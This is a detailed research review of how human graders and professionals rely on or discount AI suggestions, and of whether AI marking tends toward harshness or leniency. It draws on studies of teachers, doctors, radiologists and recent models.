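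The first row also shows that people and GPT-4 tended to make errors on the same messages. The correlation between their errors was about 0.25, so GPT-4's answers were a less independent check than its accuracy alone suggests.

A wrong verdict did more harm than a right one did good. Across all 95 participants, seeing the verdict alone raised the error rate by about 18 points when GPT-4 was wrong and lowered it by about 7 points when it was right. If GPT-4 is right with probability *p*, the change in accuracy is

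7*p* − 18(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.8, the gain is about 2 points. It disappears when *p* falls to about 0.73 (using the unrounded figures), and below that the suggestions make people less accurate. The calculation assumes people would follow a less accurate AI just as readily, which they might if nobody told them how often it was wrong.

Accepting every GPT-4 verdict would have given participants 80% accuracy, more than either group achieved under any condition. Unless they could tell which verdicts were wrong, this was their best strategy. Judged by strategy, they therefore relied on GPT-4 too little, even though they often accepted its mistakes.

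The tutors followed GPT-4 less than the non-tutors did, and were less accurate as a result. Chen and colleagues describe this as experts under-relying on AI. But the tutors were no better than the non-tutors without GPT-4's help, and their average age was 22, so their results are weak evidence of what a teacher with 20 years' experience would do.

The researchers also made the first five suggestions correct so that participants would not lose confidence in the AI. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows that people's early experiences with a system strongly affect how they use it later. These correct suggestions may therefore have made participants more willing to accept the wrong ones that followed.

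### What explanations change

Participants in Chen and colleagues' study were more likely to agree with GPT-4 when they saw written reasoning with its verdict than when they saw the verdict alone, whether GPT-4 was right or wrong. The reasoning lowered their error rate by about 3 points when GPT-4 was right and raised it by about 7 points when it was wrong. Both changes were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the conditions with and without highlighting. Highlighting had no clear effect on either kind of error.

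Neither form of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy. Reasoning raised it by about 1.4 points, because GPT-4 was right four times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same, reasoning would reduce accuracy once GPT-4 was right less than about two thirds of the time. Reasoning mainly made GPT-4 more persuasive. If it had helped people check the verdict, they would have accepted fewer wrong verdicts and also rejected fewer correct ones.

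Participants also took longer to judge a message when they saw an explanation of any kind, between 10 and 13 seconds compared with about 6 or 7 for the verdict alone. Chen and colleagues wonder whether a busy teacher would read the explanations or just accept the verdict.

In Ghana, evaluators who saw GPT-4's rationale followed its marks more often, but only for answers that applicants had written themselves. Awuah and colleagues speculate that evaluators could tell from the rationale that GPT-4 had not considered chatbot use, so they dismissed it when they suspected that a chatbot had written the answer. If that is right, a rationale can also help a marker see what the AI has left out. This would improve the final mark only if the omission mattered, and the assessment results suggest that it didn't here.

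### Teaching assistants who accept or edit AI judgements

A university trial comes closer to ordinary marking. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) built a tool, FeedbackWriter, for an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each rubric item, FeedbackWriter highlights relevant sentences in the essay, rates the requirement as met or unmet, and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can reverse the rating, and can use, edit or ignore the comment.

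The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. For the first of two assignments, one group received feedback that assistants had written with AI suggestions from FeedbackWriter, and the other received feedback written without them. The groups swapped for the second assignment. Students' revisions were better after AI-assisted feedback by half a standard deviation, roughly the difference between the 50th and 70th percentiles. The groups did not differ significantly on a later test of what they had learned.

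The improvement was larger when assistants adopted more of the AI's constructive comments. The study did not randomize how many they adopted, so this doesn't show that they should have adopted more. Assistants presumably adopted more comments when the comments were good, and good comments would help students most. The outcome measures how useful the comments were to students, and a comment can be useful even if the mark beside it is wrong.

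Assistants told Lu and colleagues that the suggestions were generally accurate, helped them spot errors they had overlooked, and were easy to correct when wrong. But assistants can only report the AI errors they noticed. A direct test would be to insert wrong judgements and count how many the assistants failed to correct.

FeedbackWriter's design may have discouraged careless acceptance. It leaves the score and the final comment blank, so the assistant has to enter or confirm each one before the student sees it. In many other marking tools, keeping a suggested mark takes less effort than changing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Some apparent trust in a machine may therefore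 be reluctance to do more work.

Two smaller studies collected human and AI judgements of the same student work but did not test whether a suggestion changes the mark a grader gives. In *When LLMs Help* (2026), a language model and teaching assistants graded work from a proof-based mathematics course and often disagreed. In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers saw three unlabelled scores for each of ten student design projects, one from a teaching assistant, one from an AI and one that combined the two, and chose the score they agreed with most. The teaching assistant's score was the most popular for six projects and the AI's for four. Without labels, the teachers judged only the scores, but they were not asked to decide whether to change a single suggested mark.

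### Marking first and seeing the suggestion second

The evaluators in Ghana had to enter their own mark before they saw GPT-4's. They gave its suggestions a weight of a little under 0.25, or between 0.35 and 0.39 after adjusting for GPT-4's lenient marks. The senior examiners in England, who saw a colleague's mark from the start, gave it an implied weight of between 0.5 and 0.67. This difference is consistent with people relying less on a suggestion once they have committed to a mark of their own.

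The comparison can't establish that the order caused the difference, because nearly everything else differed too. The examiners saw marks and annotations from a trained colleague, while the evaluators saw marks that were usually higher than their own, from an unfamiliar program. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to show the same suggestion to some graders before they mark and to others afterwards, and compare both groups with graders who see no suggestion.

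Relying less on the suggestions is an advantage only when they deserve little weight. If GPT-4's marks deserved a weight of about 0.6, committing to a first mark may have led the evaluators to give too little weight to advice that would have helped them.

A first mark may also differ from the mark an evaluator would have given alone. Evaluators knew before they began reading whether they would later see GPT-4's mark, and when they would, they spent about 10% less time on their first reading. Their first marks were also slightly higher, averaging 3.02 compared with 2.96 on unassisted applications. After they saw GPT-4's marks, the average rose to 3.09. About half of the difference in final marks between assisted and unassisted applications therefore existed before evaluators saw GPT-4's mark for the answer. This could be chance, or evaluators may have marked less strictly because they expected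 a second opinion.

The same evaluators marked applications both with and without seeing GPT-4's marks. After seeing dozens of generous marks from GPT-4, an evaluator might become more generous even when working alone. If so, the comparison between assisted and unassisted marks would underestimate GPT-4's influence. Including a separate group of evaluators who never saw GPT-4's marks would have avoided this problem.

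Evaluators took longer with GPT-4's help, averaging 193 seconds per answer compared with 170 seconds without it, even though their first reading was quicker. They spent the extra time mainly on answers where they disagreed with GPT-4, presumably because they reread them.

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), which compared human and AI marks on handwritten university exams, a single examiner finished marking 35 papers before looking at any of the AI's marks and kept the two sets in separate spreadsheets. This prevented the AI from influencing the human marks, but it also means the study offers no evidence of how far an examiner would follow the AI's marks.

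### Why a human label is needed

Awuah and colleagues link the high override rate to algorithm aversion. Their experiment can't show this, because the evaluators never received a colleague's mark. Since the evaluators agreed with one another on only 44% of answers, they might have kept their own marks just as often if the suggestions had come from a colleague.

Participants in Chen and colleagues' study made more mistakes when they saw wrong verdicts from GPT-4, but wrong verdicts from an experienced tutor might have misled them even more.

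Labelling half of GPT-4's marks as a colleague's would also distinguish between two explanations for why evaluators penalised AI-generated answers. Perhaps they trusted GPT-4 less on these answers because it was a machine judging a machine's work. Or perhaps they would have overruled any adviser who gave high marks to an essay they believed a chatbot had written.

### Two registered trials with teachers

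The Greek researchers have registered two more trials that include teachers who see no AI suggestion. The registry entries contain no results, and no paper from either trial appears to have been published by early October 2026.

In the first, which Goulas and colleagues registered in September 2025, teachers mark several short examples of student work. They see no AI suggestion, an AI's suggested mark, or the same mark with an explanation. The researchers hoped to recruit 1,500 teachers and planned to vary the accuracy of the suggestion on some examples, to measure how often teachers accept correct marks and how often they accept wrong ones.

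The explanation combines a one-sentence rationale with information about the task and the rubric. If teachers who see it mark more accurately, it may have persuaded them, helped them check the suggestion, or reminded them of the rubric. Giving some teachers the rubric information without an AI mark would help separate these possibilities. The entry is also inconsistent about the randomization. It describes a random choice for each example, but elsewhere it lists the individual teacher as the unit of randomization, with a planned 500 teachers in each group. Randomizing by example would let researchers compare the same teacher's marks with and without a suggestion, while randomizing by teacher would keep suggestions on earlier examples from influencing the no-suggestion group.

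The second trial involves real, handwritten student work. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to recruit 3,000 teachers and have each mark one script. A thousand would mark without AI, a thousand could use an ordinary chatbot, and a thousand could use an assistant that the researchers had trained for the task. The assistant would give fair guidance to half of this last group and systematically harsh guidance to the other half. The researchers would also vary the student's name to see whether teachers mark identical work differently and whether AI help reduces or increases the difference. They scheduled the trial to end in July 2026.

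Comparing the harsh assistant with the fair one, and both with no AI, should show how far harsh guidance lowers teachers' marks. There is no lenient assistant, so the trial can't show whether generous guidance has an equally strong effect. Teachers given an assistant may not use it, so the average effect will understate its influence on those who do. The researchers plan to ask teachers how they used it, but those who choose to use it may differ from those who don't.

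Even with 3,000 teachers, the trial could miss some small effects. If marks for the script vary as much as they did for the sample exercise in the first Greek experiment, comparing the 500 teachers in the harsh group with the 500 in the fair group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 marks. With two student names, the harsh assistant would have to change the effect of a name by about 0.8 marks for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the change. Marks for a single script may vary less than they did in the Greek experiment, in which case the trial could detect smaller effects.

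Neither trial includes a colleague's suggested mark, so neither can show whether teachers would have followed the same suggestion as closely if a colleague had made it.

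## Human and machine labels in experiments outside marking

Psychologists and economists have compared human and machine advice for decades, mostly using forecasts, estimates and diagnoses. They disagree about which source people prefer, and the Greek result doesn't fit a simple preference for either. If teachers always gave an algorithm more weight than a colleague, the algorithm's label would widen the grading gap for both harsh and lenient errors, and if they always gave it less, the label would narrow both gaps. With the algorithm's label, the Greek teachers left a clearly wider gap only for harsh errors.

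### Three findings that seem to conflict

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' details and forecast how successful each applicant had been compared with classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

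Some participants began with 15 practice applicants. After each one, they saw the true result next to the model's forecast, their own, or both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more applicants, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A general preference for one's own judgement can't explain this, because it would affect the control group too. The result was the same when participants chose between the model and another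 participant's forecasts.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference. Participants moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who made forecasts regularly. Logg and colleagues also note that earlier evidence of aversion to algorithms often came from matters of taste, such as books, films and jokes, or from people who had already seen the algorithm err.

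According to the literature review in Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trust algorithms less for seemingly subjective tasks, such as recommending jokes, and more for seemingly measurable ones, such as buying stocks. However, Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation even in forecasts of romantic attraction, so perceived objectivity is not the whole explanation.

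The three findings are compatible. Someone may give more weight to advice from an unfamiliar algorithm than to advice from a stranger, especially when the task looks like a calculation, and then abandon the algorithm after seeing it fail. The studies also measure reliance differently. A person who would give a model's forecast a weight of 0.4 would reject it entirely if she had to choose between its forecasts and her own.

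Teachers don't usually face such a choice, because they can adjust a suggested mark. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. The 2015 experiments therefore probably overstate how much aversion to expect from a teacher who can change the mark.

Those experiments don't necessarily predict a smaller gap under the algorithm's label in Greece, even though any teacher who read the checklist could see that the grader had made a mistake. Losing confidence in a source affects later decisions, and the Greek teachers saw only one suggested mark. A teacher who marks a whole class's work with the same tool is more like Dietvorst's participants.

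### Danish doctors and a familiar test

Most of the people in these early experiments had no professional knowledge of the task. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested the effect of a label on 372 Danish primary care doctors. The doctors each read descriptions of six hypothetical patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, they estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated the probability again. The researchers told some doctors, chosen at random, that the result came from an AI tool, and told the others that it came from a dipstick, a strip that doctors routinely use to test urine.

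Both groups learned that the result would be positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected ones. A positive result is therefore twice as common among infected patients as among uninfected ones (80% against 40%) and doubles the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as common among infected patients (20% against 60%) and cuts the odds to a third. A doctor who starts with a 50% estimate of infection should move to 67% after a positive result and to 25% after a negative one.

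On average, doctors changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by about 10.9 after an AI result, or 41% less. Doubts about the stated accuracy are unlikely to explain the difference, because it was almost the same among doctors who had previously thought the dipstick less accurate than the figures they were given, and who should have seen the AI tool as an improvement.

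Much of the difference came from doctors who ignored the AI. In the AI group, 34% of doctors changed their estimates by less than three points in most of their cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. Assuming these doctors did not change their estimates at all, the others changed theirs by an average of about 16.5 points for the AI and 19.8 for the dipstick. On that assumption, more than half of the label's effect comes from the larger share of doctors who ignored the AI, and the rest from the other doctors following it less closely than the dipstick. The average gaps in the Greek experiment could hide a similar split among teachers.

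When doctors did use the AI result, they treated positive and negative results as equally informative. They responded to positive results about as much as they should have, but too little to negative ones. They did not make this mistake with the dipstick, so they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick result.

This shows that professionals' use of a machine's advice can depend on whether the advice is positive or negative. But the Danish pattern concerns how informative doctors found a positive or negative result, not whether the result was wrong, because the patients were hypothetical and had no true diagnosis. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors had learned in training how to interpret a negative dipstick but had no such rule for the AI. Teachers have no comparable training in what a colleague's low mark means.

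Doctors might also have responded less to AI because its information was less new to them. They were told that the tool used the patient's clinical history, some of which they had already read in the case description.

A second stage of the experiment makes this explanation less likely. Doctors saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, after reading either that the AI had already used the dipstick result or that it had not. They should have responded less to the pair when the AI had used the dipstick result, but they responded almost as much. If doctors largely ignored an overlap that the researchers had pointed out, they probably hadn't allowed for a subtler one in the first stage.

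This study is hard to apply to teachers mainly because it compared the AI with a dipstick rather than a person. The doctors preferred a familiar instrument to an unfamiliar one. Their responses don't show how they would have treated the same information from another doctor, so the 41% does not measure a preference for human advice.

### Radiologists who undervalued AI and still relied on it wrongly

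*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared 227 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's past performance and saw 50 examples of its output. The study measured accuracy against the assessments of five experienced chest specialists, much as the average of several examiners' marks can serve as the fair mark for an essay.

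The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On average, seeing its predictions brought their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but reduced it when the AI was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

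The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common its prediction is among patients with the disease than among patients without it. A radiologist who used both sources correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own reading.

The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20%, and the AI's prediction is four times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. Under the estimated weights, she moves to about 30% whether or not the AI's evidence is new. That is too low if the evidence is entirely new, because the right answer is then 50%, and too high if the AI has only picked up the same shadow she saw, because the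 right answer is then still 20%.

A teacher could neglect the overlap between her own reading and a marking system's in the same way, so she could over-rely on a particular mark even if she gives AI advice a low weight in general. But the radiologists never saw the same predictions under a colleague's name, so the low value of *b* does not show that they were averse to machines.

Other doctors seem to have trusted AI too much. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), a trade press article, describes two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence. In one of them, the treatment had no effect. Profession alone clearly doesn't determine whether people follow a machine too much or too little.

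### Evaluators of answers and receivers of feedback

Antoniou's own experiment looks more like marking. She asked 349 people in the United Kingdom, recruited online, to judge whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and paid them £0.50 for each correct judgement. Some saw objective questions, which had clear mathematical answers, and others saw subjective ones, which involved judgement or policy. Some participants read that the answers came from economists, some read that they came from AI chatbots, and the rest received no information about the source. Three of the five answers were correct in every group.

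Antoniou found no significant difference between the economist and chatbot labels for either the subjective questions (p = 0.418) or the objective ones (p = 0.746). For the objective questions, she also tested whether any difference was small enough to ignore, with a limit of 1.5 net votes (the number of answers judged correct minus the number judged incorrect).

Changing one judgement from incorrect to correct raises the net votes by two, so the limit of 1.5 net votes equals 0.75 of an answer out of five, or 15 percentage points. The experiment therefore rules out a strong preference on objective questions, but does not rule out a modest one. The Greek label effect for harsh errors was also modest, at 0.3 marks out of ten.

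Another difference is that Antoniou's participants were told who had written the answer, while the Greek teachers were told who had marked it. Her study is better evidence of how teachers might treat an essay they believe a chatbot wrote. They could judge such an essay without prejudice and still give too much or too little weight to a machine's suggested mark.

*AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) studied 273 trainee teachers in Germany. Each read one piece of feedback on a learning goal for a mathematics lesson. An expert, a fellow student or ChatGPT-4 had written it, but the trainees were not told which. They guessed the source, rated the feedback and rewrote the learning goal. Of those who received ChatGPT-4's feedback, 36% identified the source correctly, barely better than chance.

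Trainees rated ChatGPT-4's feedback higher when they thought a person had written it. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who attributed it to a fellow student rated its usefulness 1.22 points higher than those who recognised it as AI-generated. Those who attributed it to an expert rated it 1.00 point higher, but this difference was not statistically significant.

These are guesses, however, not randomly assigned labels. A trainee may have concluded that a machine wrote a message because they found it unhelpful. Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the messages but acknowledge that the association could run in either direction.

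The trainees' beliefs about the source were unrelated to how many of the suggestions they used. This is weak evidence that the bias affects opinions but not actions, because the instructions told trainees to implement the feedback and not their own ideas, which left little room for distrust to influence the revision. The analysis also included only 160 of the 273 trainees. The trainees were receiving feedback rather than marking, so none of them had to decide whether a pupil should keep a mark that someone else had proposed.

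Jacobsen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mertens and colleagues (2025) that provides stronger evidence about attitudes. Teachers saw AI-written feedback under randomly assigned labels and rated it as less credible, useful and fair when it was labelled as AI. 73% preferred the version attributed to a teacher. Explaining how a language model produces its output did not change their ratings.

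### Which comparisons with teachers are sound

The table shows how five of these studies differ from the Greek experiment.

| Study | Participants | Task | Alternative to the AI | Information about accuracy | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | Experienced teachers | Marking a pupil's answer | A colleague | A checklist showing that the suggested mark was wrong | Harsh or lenient |
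| Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) | Laboratory and online participants | Forecasting, such as students' success | Their own or another participant's forecasts | Results of practice forecasts, for some | Not varied by the researchers |
| Huang and colleagues | Primary care doctors | Estimating the probability of infection | A dipstick test | Stated error rates | No true answer; results positive or negative |
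| Agarwal and colleagues | Radiologists | Reading chest X-rays | No AI prediction | Past performance and 50 examples | Not varied by the researchers |
| Antoniou | UK adults recruited online | Judging economics answers | Economists, or no named source | None about the source | Correct and incorrect answers mixed |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | Trainee teachers | Rating and using feedback | An expert or fellow student, guessed by the trainee | None about the source | Not applicable |

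Logg's professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and both groups of doctors gave AI too little weight, so one would have expected the Greek teachers to discount the algorithm too. But those experts were judging uncertain cases and had reason to think their own knowledge added something, while the Greek teachers had a checklist that gave them the answer. Expertise may make people resist a machine's advice on hard questions without making them more careful about an error they could easily check.

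The type of task doesn't explain the Greek result either. If people trust algorithms more on objective tasks, using a checklist should have led the Greek teachers to favour the algorithm for both kinds of error, but they showed no clear sign of doing so for lenient errors.

None of the five other studies can confirm that the label's effect depends on the direction of the error. An experiment would need to give people advice that was wrong in each direction, under both a human and a machine label. Huang and colleagues came closest by varying the direction of the result, but they used a dipstick as the comparison rather than a person, and their results were not errors.

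The sizes of the effects also can't be safely compared across studies. The calculation that gave English examiners a weight of between 0.5 and 0.67 on a colleague's mark would give the radiologists a weight of about 0.18 on the AI's prediction. This gap is weak evidence that experts trust people more than machines, because the examiners also saw their colleague's annotations and were reviewing that colleague's work, while the radiologists were making their own diagnoses. Any of these differences could matter more than whether the advice came from a person or a machine.

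The experiment with Danish doctors shows that a randomly assigned label can change how professionals use a result, even when they know how accurate the result is. This makes a similar effect among teachers more plausible, but it doesn't show whether teachers would follow an algorithm more or less than a colleague.

The experiment by Mertens and colleagues most closely matches the Greek findings on teachers' opinions. Both studies assigned labels at random, asked teachers to rate the source or its work, and found lower ratings for the machine. But the Greek teachers who saw the harsh mark labelled as the algorithm's rated the grader lower and still left more of its error uncorrected. A teacher's low opinion of AI is therefore poor evidence that she will correct its marks.

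## Whether AI marks err towards harshness or leniency

The Greek teachers left a clearly wider gap when the suggested mark was labelled as coming from an algorithm, but only if that mark was too low. How much this matters in schools depends on how often AI marks are too low. Many studies report only how closely AI marks agree with human ones. Studies that report whether AI marks are harsher or more lenient find that this varies with the model, the task and the instructions.

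### How close agreement can hide a constant bias

Suppose six scripts deserve 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10. One system gives every script two marks too few, another gives every script two too many, and a third alternates between two too many and two too few.

| | Always too low | Always too high | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks given | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5, 2, 7, 4, 9, 6 |
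| Correlation with the fair marks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Mean absolute error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bias (average of AI mark minus fair mark) | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Bias shows whether an AI system marks harshly or leniently, but correlation, quadratic weighted kappa and mean absolute error do not. Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, so taking two marks off every script does not change the correlation. Quadratic weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements most, falls when there is a constant bias, but by the same amount in either direction. Mean absolute error also ignores direction.

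AI models whose marks correlate about equally well with instructors' marks can still differ in how harsh or lenient they are. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) compared three models' marks with instructors' marks for 3,041 answers to computer science questions, marked out of 10. The correlations were similar, at 0.813 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.785 for Qwen-flash and 0.815 for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. But DeepSeek's marks were on average 0.55 points below the instructors' marks, while Qwen's were 1.28 above and Gemini's 0.06 above.

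A bias near zero doesn't mean that harsh errors are rare, because lenient errors can cancel them out. The mean absolute error is the average under-marking per script plus the average over-marking, and the bias is the over-marking minus the under-marking. Therefore

average under-marking = (mean absolute error − bias) / 2

Gemini's mean absolute error was 1.22, so it under-marked by an average of (1.22 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.58 marks per answer and over-marked by slightly more. Average under-marking was 0.97 marks for DeepSeek and 0.17 for Qwen. These under-marking figures are more useful here than the bias because the Greek result concerns harsh errors.

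It is often impossible to calculate whether AI marks err towards harshness or leniency. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Most measures of agreement lay between 0.30 and 0.80, with extremes of −0.10 and 0.97 for kappa. The review does not cover whether the AI marks were too harsh or too lenient. It describes mainly older models, since 32 of the studies used GPT-4 and 22 used GPT-3.5. Only three studies focused on elementary school pupils.

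### Current models and teaching assistants

In the most recent comparison, every model marked harshly. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, asked seven models to mark 56 student data projects that teaching assistants had already marked. The comparison uses 22 rubric items worth 100 points in total. The table's figures for under-marking and over-marking are calculated from the published bias and mean absolute error.

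| Model | Bias | Average under-marking | Average over-marking | Correlation with assistants' marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 48.1 | 0.0 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 41.3 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 41.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 27.3 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 21.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 12.1 | 1.9 | 0.69 |
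| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 0.46 |

GPT-6 Sol seems to have given no project a higher total than the assistant did. Opus 5.5's ranking of the projects was closest to the assistants' ranking, but its marks were 41 points lower on average. Haiku 4.5's marks had the smallest bias and the weakest correlation with the assistants' marks.

The conditions may have made the models harsher than they would be in normal use. The models marked with a slightly modified rubric and without an execution report, which records whether a project's code runs and its paper renders. In the main experiment's rubric, five items worth a total of 21 points get zero if the paper does not render. A model that assumed the paper did not render could therefore have withheld up to 21 points, less than half of GPT-6 Sol's shortfall. The rubric also gives zero overall for certain breaches, including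 any sign that the work is a class paper. Alexander compares totals summed from individual items, so these overall zeros probably don't affect the results, but the appendix leaves this unclear.

The assistants' marks may also have been generous. Some of the students had never written code before the course, and an assistant might give credit for progress where a model applies the rubric literally. This could explain why all seven biases are negative, but not why they differ by up to 42 points, since the assistants' marks were the same for every model (apart from the six projects missing for Haiku). Chance variation is also too small to explain these differences, because in the main experiment, three marks by the same model for the same AI-written project differed by only about 4 percentage points on average.

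The main experiment also suggests that some models are consistently stricter than others. When all seven marked the same AI-written projects, Opus 5.5 gave 55% on average and GPT-6 Sol 57%, while Gemini and Haiku both gave 78%.

A model can mark a class too low overall and still be too lenient about a particular serious mistake. Alexander planted errors in a project that had scored 95% on average. A false headline result lowered the average only to 92%, and Opus 5.5 gave the project 82% both with and without it.

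### The direction changes with the task

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models gave physics essays an average of 52.4 out of 100, while human markers gave an average of 66.3. Adding the marking guidance that the human markers had used raised the models' average to only 53.6.

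Adding five sets of marked essays as well raised the models' average mark to 64.0, close to the human average. But their ranking of the essays was still unrelated to the human ranking. They seem to have learned what marks were usual, but not how to recognise the better essays. The human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either, so the study can't establish whose judgement of an individual essay was right.

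The models were only slightly harsher than human markers on scientific plots, giving 72.2% on average against 76.8%. On structured physics questions, their marks were close to human ones across most of the scale, but the worst disagreements went from mostly lenient to mostly harsh when the models received a correct solution. Without it, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that human markers gave zero, and zero to 9 that human markers gave full marks. With it, the numbers were 2 and 12. The solution helped the models catch wrong answers, but they also rejected right ones that looked different from it. For example, they gave zero for 9.361 when the official answer was 9.4 yards.

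Giving the models deliberately false solutions did much more damage, raising the average error of their combined marks from 13% to 32% of the available marks, as they marked down correct answers. GPT-3.5 had written all the answers, so the figures might differ for pupils' answers. But a teacher who pastes in a mark scheme containing a mistake should expect the AI to mark correct answers too harshly.

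Other recent studies found that AI marked leniently. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a study, co-authored by William Kay of Cardiff University, in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 undergraduate bioscience essays under four sets of instructions. ChatGPT's average marks were higher than the human averages in all but one case. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, Claude Opus 4.6 marked handwritten exams 0.68 marks too high out of 20, although its marks had a 0.97 correlation with the examiner's. This result is based on 20 papers and one examiner.

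The same model can be harsh on one set of work and lenient on another. DeepSeek, the strict model in Zhao and colleagues' study, marked questions on software architecture 1.16 too low but questions on Spring Boot, a programming framework, 0.32 too high. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), Gemini 2 Flash marked 9th-grade essays 1.11 points too low out of 27 and 12th-grade essays 1.73 too high. GPT-4.1 marked the 12th-grade essays 4.68 too high.

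AI may mark difficult criteria more harshly. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) found that most of the models it tested gave lower marks than teaching assistants did, by the widest margin on the hardest items. Gemma3-27b, which had almost no overall bias, marked those items too generously.

### What older models did

GPT-4o and its predecessors were not consistently harsh or lenient either. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes an analysis of 13,121 essays from grades 8 to 12 by ETS, the American testing organisation. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.8 and human markers gave 3.7. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* cites earlier studies in which ChatGPT 3.5 marked English-language essays lower than examiners did, while ChatGPT-4 marked medical students' short answers higher than human markers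 did. The difference for ChatGPT-4 disappeared when it had a rubric for the specific question.

Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, report average differences "of tiny magnitudes" between GPT-4's marks and instructors' marks. Their trials covered 3,080 short answers from 271 students in 2023 and 2024. For each question, the instructor first marked about ten answers as examples for GPT-4.

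The small differences were in how well a mark matched the student's other results, how often students asked for a re-mark, and how helpful they found the feedback, rather than in the marks themselves. Students challenged only 1.41% of marks, and challenged instructors' marks slightly more often than GPT-4's. This suggests that GPT-4 made few harsh errors that students thought worth contesting. The challenges provide little evidence about lenient errors, because no student asked for a lower mark.

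The table converts each bias to a percentage of its marking scale. It leaves out studies that don't give an average difference on a clear scale.

| Study | Work marked | Models | Bias, % of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Students' data projects | Seven models from 2025 and 2026 | −6 to −48 |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics essays | Five models | −14 (−2 with marked examples) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Scientific plots | Three of the five | −5 |
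| *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* | Handwritten exams | Claude Opus 4.6 | +3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Computer science answers | DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen | −6, +1, +13 |
| *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* | 12th-grade essays | Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4.1 | +6, +17 |
| FutureEd | School essays | GPT-4o | −18 |

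In the recent comparisons, AI marks are more often harsh than lenient, but not often enough for a teacher to assume harshness. Of the two rows on school essays, one shows harsher marking and the other more lenient marking.

### Strong work and weak work

Opposite errors at the two ends of the scale can also cancel out in an average. In the study that Times Higher Education describes, ChatGPT raised the marks of weaker essays and lowered those of stronger ones. In the ETS analysis, human markers gave 732 essays the top mark of 6, whereas GPT-4o gave it to three.

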